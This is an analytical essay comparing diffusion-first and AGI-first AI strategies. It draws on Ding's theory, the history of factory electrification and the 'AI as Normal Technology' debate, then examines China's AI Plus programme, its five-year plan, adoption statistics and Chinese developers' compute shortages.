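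The older view, leading-sector theory, holds that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. While it has little competition, it earns high profits that it can turn into power. The political scientist Daniel Drezner summarised the theory with the phrase "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* contrasts this with Ding's view.

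The two theories imply different policies. A government that believes in leading sectors will pay for cutting-edge research, train a few outstanding experts and try to stop its best technology from leaking abroad. One that agrees with Ding will spend more on technical colleges and worry less about leaks. The AGI-first strategy resembles the leading-sector approach, though its supporters often go further and expect a permanent lead.

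### Three industrial revolutions

Britain led in both invention and adoption during the first industrial revolution, so its case does little to show which mattered more. Leading-sector theorists credit its textile and steam-engine industries. Ding credits the spread of machinery through many industries, according to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. Britain had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers, and its trade associations connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes gave night lectures to working people. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but economic historians generally find that steam added little to British productivity until after 1830.

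Germany is a better test of whether dominating a new industry is enough to put a country ahead. Its chemists were the best in the world, and by 1913 its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but it was the United States that overtook Britain and stayed in front. Ding argues that this happened because American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts. Identical parts let a worker assemble a machine without filing each piece to fit, and the tools that cut gun parts could also cut parts for sewing machines and bicycles. American armouries worked out the method in the first half of the nineteenth century, and Drezner dates the resulting burst of productivity to the end of the century. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, add that American firms also used basic chemical processes across more industries than German firms did.

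Computers spread more widely through the American economy than through Japan's, especially in services. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and in the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But American universities had turned programming into a standard degree, so ordinary businesses could hire programmers. Still, in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The American productivity boom came in the 1990s, more than 20 years after the first microprocessor.

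David Kang, another of the reviewers, doubts that computers explain why Japan's economy never matched America's. Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up because it had only about a third of the American population. Ding replies that Japan had about half the American population, that its output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level, and that its total output reached 71 percent. Ding's reply is more convincing. But Kang points out that Japan's economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019, and blames governments that avoided reform. Slow computerisation may have been one cause of Japan's stagnation or just another symptom of it.

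Only the German and Japanese cases compare a leading inventor with a better adopter. The United States was the better adopter and came out ahead both times, but it also had more people and a bigger home market than either rival. Ding also tests the theory beyond the great powers by comparing software skills and computerisation across many countries. That comparison makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to the United States, but it can't show what makes one great power overtake another.

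### Why factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling power (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). A typical factory then had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned steel shafts running under the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

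The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. This helped because the mill was some distance from its water power, but the loom workers would hardly have noticed the change.

In the 1890s some firms began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. A workshop could then run late without turning every shaft in the building. Factories typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal this way, but energy was at most about 3 percent of production costs, so the change cut those costs by less than 1 percent.

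The large gains came when firms put a motor on every machine. Factories no longer needed overhead shafts to carry power, so they could arrange machines in the order of the work and hang cranes where the shafts had been. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker collected reports from manufacturers who had adopted electric drive. Many reported producing 20 or 30 percent more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Yet in 1926 engineers were still defending the group system, in which one motor drove several machines through a shaft.

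The table shows the electrification of American factories. The figures are Devine's, except for the 1919 share of power, which comes from *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003).

| Year | Share of machine power from electric motors | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
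| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28 percent between 1899 and 1919, and then by 72 percent over the next decade. In 1919, electric motors supplied half of all factory power, but each dollar of equipment still produced less than it had in 1899.

David and Wright give several reasons for the delay. Old factories still worked, and scrapping them rarely paid. Grid electricity became cheap only after about 1914, when large regional utilities took over from small local plants. Many firms needed new buildings to get the full benefit, and they waited until the investment boom of the 1920s to build them. When the gains came, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

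Electricity doesn't explain all of the surge in productivity, though. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers. David and Wright think the surge was so large because these changes in the labor market coincided with the new factories.

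Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan relied entirely on borrowed technology, yet by 1930 its factories were more electrified than those in the United States. Later adopters could copy what worked and skip the decades of trial and error.

Countries that adopted electricity did not all gain equally. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which excludes the growth in output due to added labour and capital, rose by 5.3 percent a year in the United States and 4.3 percent in Japan in the 1920s, but by only 1.9 percent a year in Britain between 1924 and 1937. One likely reason is that American high schools produced workers who could read instructions, do arithmetic and learn new routines. That supports Ding's emphasis on education, but suggests that general schooling can matter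 as much as engineering degrees. The differences between countries also suggest that a country can install a technology quickly and still gain relatively little from it.

### China's diffusion deficit

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding 2024) applies the argument to China. Most assessments of China's strength measure new discoveries through figures such as research spending, scientific papers and patents. Ding wants them to give more weight to how well a country spreads technology, and finds that China does much worse on that measure. The book points to gaps in software engineering, businesses' use of technology and the economy's ability to absorb computing. It concludes that the United States is better placed to train the people who will put AI to use.

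Ding (2023) made the same argument to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose members apparently weren't persuaded, since the commission called for a Manhattan Project nearly two years later. Ding has since complained that American officials are fixated on keeping inventions from leaking to China, and calls it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students who would add to the U.S. supply of AI engineers.

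But Ding's theory can't settle the argument about a Manhattan Project for AGI, because it concerns economic growth over decades. Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that the theory had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. Someone who fears a cyberweapon that could disable a country's power grid can accept Ding's account of machine tools and still want their country to build AGI first.

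The claim about China may also be going out of date. Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion* suggested to Ding that powerful technology companies and new enthusiasm for open-source software might be closing the gap. Kang raises an older difficulty, citing Ding's own book, which attributes 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to greater efficiency rather than more workers and machines. A poor country mostly becomes more efficient by adopting what richer ones already know, so China must have been spreading some technologies well. Ding could answer that copying foreign factories is easier than putting software into millions of small firms. Ding also notes that China's economy is still only about 65 percent the size of the American one, with a wider gap in efficiency.

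### Hindsight and the choice of cases

There have been so few industrial revolutions that conclusions about them depend heavily on which technology a historian treats as important. The second industrial revolution produced electricity, chemicals, cars and machine tools. Ding explains America's rise mainly through machine tools, which American firms happened to spread best. If we choose the technology after we know which country won, the theory is almost certain to fit.

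Economists don't agree on a list of general-purpose technologies. David and Wright complain that proposed lists have grown too long and now include lasers, the waterwheel and even the factory system. Drezner points out that a government can't use the theory unless it can identify the right technology in advance. If green energy turns out to matter more than AI, a country that focused on AI may have trained the wrong engineers. Ding cites work by Sergio Petralia, who measures how many fields of invention have patents that mention a technology. This measure could help governments identify such technologies early, and AI would presumably score well on it.

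Hindsight also affects the account of institutions. Wei and Solingen object that Ding identifies good training systems by looking at where technology spread, when the theory should predict which systems will work. Ding concedes that the book doesn't specify this. Effective training took the form of night lectures in one century and computer science degrees in another, so the theory offers only general guidance to a minister deciding what to build today.

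Drezner adds that the theory leaves out politics. If the gains take decades, no elected leader will still be in office when they arrive. Ding agrees that this is a problem and suggests another, that the benefits of diffusion are spread thinly over many people, while aid to a leading industry goes to a few firms that will lobby for it. This may help explain why governments keep choosing leading sectors even if Ding is right.

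### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the path of electricity. In their 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will change the economy, but only slowly, even if models improve fast, because a technology's benefits and harms come when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the development and adoption of a technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Early users then learn what it can do, perhaps by making simple apps of their own. Finally, organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model mainly speeds up the early ones. The website of the same name gives the example of air traffic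 control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

Their evidence includes about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because mistakes have serious consequences and newer methods are harder to check. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

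Anthropic (2025) reported that AI reached a level of use in two years that took the internet about five, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that AI has spread faster in the United States than the internet or the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, whereas a computer was a major purchase. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are old, though the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it still holds. An office where everyone drafts emails with AI may be like the mill in Taftville, which had a new motor but kept its old shafts.

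*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds that the early stages of a new technology's development have become shorter. It puts the time from breakthrough to first usable product at 14 years for electricity and six for both computing and AI. These numbers depend heavily on the chosen milestones. For example, the paper counts GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as AI's first usable product, though few people outside research ever used it. Electricity's longest delay also came later, after products were already on sale.

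### Could AI install itself?

An AI system might be able to redesign the factory around it, which an electric motor couldn't do, and this is the best reason to doubt that the next few decades will resemble the 1920s. AI can already do part of the work of moving a firm's records, rewriting its old software and training its staff. Wei and Solingen, who are broadly sympathetic to Ding, ask whether AI might be the exception that drives its own diffusion.

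*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, goes much further. It argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that cautious hospitals are weak evidence of that speed. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval. A chatbot fits into existing work because people can consult it as they would a colleague.

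The group's central argument is about AI laboratories, which face little regulation, are very good at using AI, and can adopt each new model at once. The group therefore expects recursive self-improvement to begin there within two to ten years and to produce systems that could help overcome the remaining obstacles, including bureaucratic ones. It accepts that factories will adopt AI more slowly, because somebody has to build robots and refit the buildings.

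Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove limits that lie outside the AI. However clever an AI is, a new drug still needs trials on people, and a society may refuse to let the AI run experiments on its economy. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic makes that judgement look weaker. But they meant their main argument to hold even if that judgement was wrong, and faster progress at an AI lab doesn't show that a ministry can reorganise any faster.

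The 69-year gap between two expert forecasts about AI probably owes more to the wording of the questions than to a belief in slow diffusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date for AI outperforming people and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues say that the later date also requires economic deployment, but the survey told people to consider what would be feasible, not what anyone would adopt.

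The past may also be a poor guide even if change is slow. The post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't prove AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and computers, since a transformation can take decades and still differ in kind from earlier ones. This argument is fair, but it doesn't establish what a government should do differently.

The answer depends on how much of the reorganising AI can do. If people still have to do most of it, the engineers and technical colleges that Ding emphasises remain the scarce resource, and a country can let others build the best models. If AI can do most of it, the best model also helps with diffusion, and the AGI-first strategy looks stronger. Even then, other countries might buy or download a model that is good enough. Japanese match factories did something similar in the 1920s, when they used German-designed machines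 and small electric motors to fight off a Swedish rival.

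## China's AI Plus programme and its five-year plan

AI Plus is the Chinese government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, public services and daily life. The name dates from the premier's 2024 work report, according to Xinhua's *China moves forward with its "AI Plus" initiative* (2025), and it copies Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign to bring ordinary businesses online. An industry's name follows the plus sign, so "AI + healthcare" means using AI in the health system. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, explained the programme to ministries and local governments in *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030, repeated much of that document in March 2026.

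The programme is broad, covering six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Industry includes farms and services as well as factories. The State Council wants consumers to buy AI-equipped cars, phones and household devices, and it wants AI to improve livelihoods through tutoring and help with medical diagnosis. It also asks for AI that improves crop breeding, handles bids for public contracts and comforts lonely people, and for new ways of organising research in philosophy.

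Officials must also assess the risk to jobs and steer innovation towards creating them. Matt Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, calls this the highest-level Chinese document he has seen that directly addresses unemployment caused by AI. Taxi drivers in Wuhan had already protested against driverless cabs. A government that puts applications first faces this problem earlier than one that waits for AGI.

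### What the 70 and 90 percent targets measure

The State Council set a target of more than 70 percent penetration for "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Its goal for 2035, which has no numerical target, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

The 2030 target is about devices and software, but commentators often describe it as 90 percent of the economy, as Singer (2025) does in the title *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*. A smart terminal can be a phone, a computer, a car, a robot or a watch, and an agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user. An official English account, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), also applies the figures to terminals and agents. The Chinese text uses the same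 word, 普及率, for both years and applies it to "applications such as" terminals and agents, so other products might count too.

It is unclear what the 70 and 90 percent are shares of. A town might have 1,000 adults, 920 of whom own a phone with an AI assistant, and 100 firms, 15 of which use an agent. Its penetration rate would be 92 percent if officials counted people and 15 percent if they counted firms. Neither rate would measure how much of the town's work depends on AI. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese and with a background in law or policy, whether the rates applied to the six fields or the whole economy. They gave different answers, and most said the text wasn't clear.

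Sheehan thinks the targets are close to impossible. That seems right if meeting them requires firms to build agents into their daily work, but too pessimistic if an AI phone is enough, because people replace their phones every few years anyway. The government's 2026 subsidies for consumer goods also cover AI-powered devices, according to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Officials could therefore announce success in 2030 without much change in how factories or hospitals work.

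Some of the follow-up plans are easier to check. In *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the government promises to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and says it wants manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models. Anyone can count the enterprises, but the government would still have to show that they had gained anything.

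### Pilot bases, procurement and local competition

Sheehan compares programmes like AI Plus to a call and response. The leadership announces that it cares about a technology, and thousands of officials, firms and universities act in response. Officials who respond well can hope for better performance marks and faster promotion. After the national AI plan of 2017, and without needing orders from the central government, a police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracked people through security cameras, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund.

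This method produces a lot of experiments quickly, including many bad ones. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that local governments built data centres to meet regional targets without checking whether anyone needed them or whether the grid could power them. Under the five-year plan, the central government is now trying to take control of this construction. Subsidised competition can also reduce profits. CSIS reports that the total profits of China's electric-car industry fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024.

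The State Council wants national "pilot bases", where firms can test an AI application under realistic conditions before they install it. By December 2026 China had more than 30 of these, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). One in Jinan is working on industrial software, such as programs for product design and production control, and plans 20 demonstration projects that other firms can copy. These projects aim to speed up the slow part of diffusion, since a small manufacturer can copy a tested arrangement more cheaply than it can invent one.

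Government purchasing is another tool, although the State Council says little about how to use it. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, reports that the finance ministry has proposed that officials discount the price of domestic products by 20 percent when comparing bids. A Chinese bid of 110 million yuan would then count as 88 million and beat a foreign bid of 100 million. The discount would help Chinese suppliers, but the hospital or ministry buying the system would still pay the full 110 million, so the goal of self-reliance partly conflicts with the goal of spreading AI cheaply.

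Some cities also issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a firm's bill for renting compute. The AI Plus document doesn't mention them and calls only for compute that is affordable and available to all. The five-year plan goes a little further, supporting government purchases of computing services and lower costs for small and medium-sized firms. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half, and that Beijing subsidises access to existing models.

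Some of these subsidies favour applications more than others. A voucher for a furniture factory pays for applications, but cheap electricity helps anyone who uses the data centre, including a laboratory that trains frontier models. The Chinese state's spending on compute therefore shouldn't all be counted as support for diffusion, or all as support for AGI.

### What Beijing has written about general AI

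Chinese leaders wanted China to be first in AI long before AI Plus. One purpose of the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) was to build "China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI". China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. This ambition was for AI in general. The plan listed manufacturing, medicine, cities, farming and defence among the uses, and it called for research to stay oriented towards applications.

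The 2017 plan mentioned general AI, but only as a research topic. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* quotes an item about "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". That item uses 通用人工智能, the Chinese phrase for general AI at the centre of the later dispute. Jamestown then claims that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the phrase, but its own quotation contradicts this.

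In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, this was the first time China's top leaders had used the term. The AI Plus document, issued two years later, did not use it.

General AI returned in the five-year plan of March 2026, which encourages work on AI agents, embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world, as in robots) and other technologies while "exploring" paths to general AI. Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is true only if we ignore the research topic from 2017, but the plan did move general AI from a list of mathematical problems to a stated direction of policy. The plan's list of research projects also includes a brain-inspired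 general intelligence system, which most commentary overlooked.

By then the first-mover language had also changed. The five-year plan refers to seizing strategic advantages in AI's industrial applications. Martin Chorzempa, writing for DigiChina, notes that it still contains military metaphors and a promise to win the initiative in fierce international competition. Beijing can be highly competitive about AI without making AGI its goal.

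### AGI or general-purpose AI?

The Chinese phrase puts "general" before "artificial intelligence", and translators have rendered it as both "artificial general intelligence" and "general artificial intelligence". The disagreement is over whether "general" means that an AI can do many kinds of task or, as in AGI, that its intelligence is as broad as a person's.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission prefers the translation "general AI". In its reading, Chinese documents use the phrase for broadly capable systems, whether or not these match human intelligence, and connect it with aims such as higher manufacturing productivity. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, translates it as "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk cites an article in the party's newspaper, People's Daily, from a couple of months after the 2023 Politburo meeting. The article contrasted general-purpose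 AI with specialised AI and described the former as at an early stage. Such articles often explain what the leadership meant, so this one is good evidence of what it meant in 2023.

Some Chinese institutions do use 通用人工智能 to mean something close to human intelligence. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city founded in 2020 with support from national ministries, aims to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. The word order doesn't settle what the phrase means, because it is also the usual Chinese translation of "AGI". AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) allows both translations but warns that the phrase needn't have the same connotations as "AGI" in English.

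In the five-year plan, at least, "general AI" probably means something more capable than today's chatbots. Right after the phrase about exploring paths to general AI, the plan calls for developing general-purpose large models alongside models for particular industries. China already had plenty of general-purpose models in 2026, so the planners had no need to explore how to get them. It's unclear from this wording whether they have in mind an AI as capable as a typical adult, one that outperforms every expert, or nothing so definite.

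### Indifferent, committed to both, or hedging?

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan says he thinks China is mostly competing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products, rather than on AGI. He attributes this partly to policy and partly to necessity, since Chinese companies have less money and fewer advanced chips than American ones. He accepts that some heads of Chinese companies talk about AGI, but finds the idea much less common there than in the United States.

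ChinaTalk made a similar case in early 2025, in an imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic, which it judged the sceptic to have won. The sceptic pointed out that China's earlier AI "megaproject" had spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry included general AI in a round of funding, the projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 chips, and the ministry grouped them with the metaverse. Regulators had also made Baidu wait months to release its chatbot to the public, which would be odd if China were racing. The believer replied that the Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, but that is about $28 billion a year, and it also covers robots, new materials and biomanufacturing.

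Its evidence predates both the State Council's AI Plus document and the five-year plan, though later events mostly fit. The government's annual work report for 2026 didn't mention AGI, according to Costigan. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to a conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) spoke of AI Plus, smart devices and manufacturing when describing China's progress, and insisted that AI stay under human control. Xi was addressing foreigners, so the speech deserves less weight than instructions to Chinese officials.

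Jamestown argues that China's leadership wants both AGI and diffusion and sees no conflict between them. In its account, diffusion brings growth and political legitimacy, and frontier research brings independence from foreign technology. It also says the AI Plus document "codified AGI-linked targets" for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

The text doesn't support that claim. Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, told an audience at Davos in 2026 that the document didn't mention AGI or chips, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He was right about AGI, though the State Council does ask for breakthroughs in AI chips. The numerical targets are for smart devices and agents, and an agent that books train tickets or answers customers' complaints is a long way from AGI. Jamestown reaches its conclusion by treating agents and large models as "applied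 AGI", a definition so loose that almost any plan for modern AI would count as a plan for AGI.

Jamestown argues more convincingly that Beijing supports both frontier research and diffusion. The State Council asks for new model architectures, better training methods and very large computing clusters. A clinic needs none of these to use an existing model. CSET makes the argument more carefully. It agrees that China is ahead of the United States in diffusion, but finds that the state also funds several routes to AGI, including large language models, brain-inspired systems, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI. Some leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most promising route, because a machine that acts in the world can keep learning from it.

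If those scientists are right, a warehouse robot is both an application and an AGI experiment, and China has much less need to choose between the two strategies. The five-year plan does mention embodied AI and general AI in the same sentence. But a robot that learns to fold cloth may learn little that helps with law or mathematics, and the scientists' hopes are not evidence that its skills will transfer.

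Beijing is hedging, according to Trivium China and AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. Both point to the verb "explore". Trivium suggests that officials doubt whether larger models are the only way to general AI, or don't want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. AI Safety in China notes that the plan gives no date for general AI, backs several technologies at once, and takes much of its wording on applications almost unchanged from AI Plus. Costigan adds that a goal that appears in a five-year plan but not in the same year's work report is probably distant.

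The post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argues that anyone who gives AGI less than half a sentence in a 140-page document probably doesn't understand what AGI would mean. That is possible, but officials who did understand it might still write only half a sentence if they thought AGI was decades away or didn't want to alarm Washington.

The published documents best fit the view that China is hedging. "Explore" is a weak verb in Chinese planning, and the State Council also uses it for new ways of organising philosophical research. The five-year plan calls for establishing pilot bases for applications, but only for feasibility studies of the largest computing clusters. Under the definitions used here, China's published strategy is applications-first, because that is where its targets are, with a modest stake in AGI.

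A secret AGI programme is still possible. Sheehan reports that another analyst, Julian Gewirtz, suspects the talk of applications might be hiding work on AGI. Sheehan can't rule this out, but notes that AI Plus will direct scarce money, chips and talent towards applications, which would be a wasteful way to hide such work. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a sudden concentration of resources together with a change of tone. Hedging also makes a shift towards AGI easier, because a country whose researchers and laboratories have kept working on general AI could speed up without starting from nothing.

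### How widely do China and the United States use AI?

On 1 December 2026 Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that AI's "overall penetration rate" in China's key industries had passed 80 percent. The figure comes from the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that coordinates AI Plus. Xinhua doesn't explain which industries are key or what a firm must do to be counted. If a firm counts once it uses a single AI camera to check for scratched paint, the figure is believable but not very informative. It also doesn't show that China has met its 2027 target of 70 percent early, because that target is for devices and agents.

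The surveys collected by CSIS cover both countries, but their results differ. In a 2024 survey of business decision-makers by SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, Chinese organisations were more likely to use generative AI, but Tech.co's *China Outpacing US in AI Use in the Workplace* notes that American ones were more likely to have fully implemented it. McKinsey's survey of March 2025 found almost no difference overall. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that a much larger share of working-age people used AI in the United States than in China, although China had far more users in total, at about 150 million against 58 million.

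Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports newer American figures from a Census Bureau survey, in which a quarter of businesses use AI, with more than 60 percent in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports polling of employees from the third quarter of the year.

| What the figure counts | China | United States |
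|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, 2024) | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations that have fully implemented it (SAS, 2024) | 19% | 24% |
| AI use in McKinsey's survey (2025; Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Working-age people who use AI (Microsoft, 2025) | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| "Penetration rate" in key industries (planning agency, 2026) | over 80% | no equivalent |
| Businesses using AI (Census Bureau, 2026) | no equivalent | about 25% |
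| Employees using AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup, 2026) | no equivalent | 53% |
| Employees using AI at work daily (Gallup, 2026) | no equivalent | 16% |

Comparing China's 80 percent with America's 25 percent doesn't show which country is ahead, because a count of businesses gives a corner shop the same weight as a car manufacturer. Suppose one firm with 997 employees uses AI and three self-employed plumbers don't. Then 25 percent of businesses use AI, but 99.7 percent of workers are in a business that does. A Chinese figure for key industries probably leaves out most one-person businesses like these.

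The American figures differ from one another just as much. In the second half of 2026, the share of Americans using AI at work was 16 percent or 53 percent, depending on how often someone had to use it to be counted. That 37-point gap is about twice the largest gap between the two countries in any of the surveys. Nobody can say with confidence which country is ahead until someone asks similar people in both the same question.

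China had about 2,027,000 industrial robots at work in 2024 and the United States had about 394,000, according to CSIS. China clearly leads in automation, but many factory robots repeat a fixed movement and need no AI. The United States is ahead in cloud computing, which firms often use to run AI. Schaefer cites an estimate that China's rate of cloud use is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

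Building the best models doesn't guarantee that a country uses them most. Reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, The Next Web (2026) says that the United States ranked 24th for the use of generative AI, at 28.3 percent of the population, compared with 61 percent in Singapore and 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates. Small, rich countries may find adoption easier for reasons that have little to do with AI policy, but they didn't have to win a race to AGI to reach higher rates of use.

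### Will AI Plus work?

Singer and Sheehan, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubted in September 2025 that it would. Their main reason is money. Internet Plus began when local governments were rich and investors were eager. Singer notes that Chinese firms' share of worldwide equity funding for AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. Sheehan reports that government revenue fell from about 25 percent of China's economy in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025, largely because local governments earn much less from selling land. Some can barely pay their staff and may have no money to act on the leadership's call.

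Private investors had become cautious too. According to Sheehan's data, Chinese AI companies received 974 investments worth about $25 billion in 2021, but only 510 worth $8.6 billion in 2024. The government had repeatedly changed its position on technology companies between 2018 and 2023, and investors who had lost money were reluctant to back its next priority.

AI is also harder to install than the services that Internet Plus spread. A nail salon could join a booking and payment app in an afternoon, but Singer expects a hospital to need months or years to fit AI to its medical routines, regulations and existing computers. State-owned companies are the easiest for Beijing to command, but Sheehan doesn't expect them to be nimble with new technology. Many rushed to adopt DeepSeek's model in early 2025, and a few months later the newsletter ChinAI described the results as "shallow, narrow,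 and slow".

Sheehan also gives reasons for optimism. The richest places, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, still have money, and most of the experiments would start there anyway. China's factories are close to its robotics companies, so engineers can test a machine, see where it fails and return with a better one within days. A programme like AI Plus also gives officials permission to try things that might not work. The State Council explicitly asks for tolerance of trial and error, which requires no funding and could matter a great deal to a cautious hospital director.

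Data may be the programme's most useful contribution. The Chinese state holds a huge amount of data that private companies can't easily obtain, and the five-year plan calls for high-quality datasets on energy, transport, manufacturing, education, healthcare and finance. The State Council also wants publicly funded work under copyright to become legally available. Sheehan thinks this might encourage judges to let AI companies train on protected material more freely. Releasing data is much cheaper than subsidising many factories, so poor local governments can do it too.

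The shortage of money has eased in some places. Paul Triolo told DigiChina in March 2026 that several Chinese makers of chips and models had recently sold shares to the public, and that some large banks aimed to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30 percent. But much of that money goes to firms that build AI. The specialist firms that adapt it to a hospital or a dye works are less likely to get any, because they have little collateral and are too small for the stock market. Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS warned before the plan's adoption that committing fully to AI does not guarantee success.

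Sheehan leans towards the pessimists, though he disagrees with Ding's view that China is bad at diffusion. He thinks China has been very good at it for 20 years, but that its old methods will work less well without the money that used to back them. Programmes of this kind usually have most of their effect within about two years, which for AI Plus means by the late summer of 2027. If AI does spread quickly through China, Sheehan expects an economic recovery, easier installation and determined entrepreneurs to have contributed more than the programme. The poorer provinces would be the best test of this, because Shenzhen would probably adopt AI quickly under any policy, whereas rapid adoption in a province whose government is short of money would be a sign that AI Plus had made a difference.

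## Chinese developers: scarce chips and learning from use

Chinese AI companies don't have enough advanced chips to serve their customers and also do all the research they want. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that delivering current products used up most of the available compute, while OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts into next-generation research. He estimated that the US had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Tang Jie of Zhipu, a rival developer, agreed that delivery was tying up compute.

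Since then, some companies have had to turn customers away. Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions within days because requests were close to exceeding its capacity. The company promised to devote "all available computing resources" to existing subscribers (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*). Taken literally, that would leave nothing for research, but the company probably meant the chips it had already set aside for customers.

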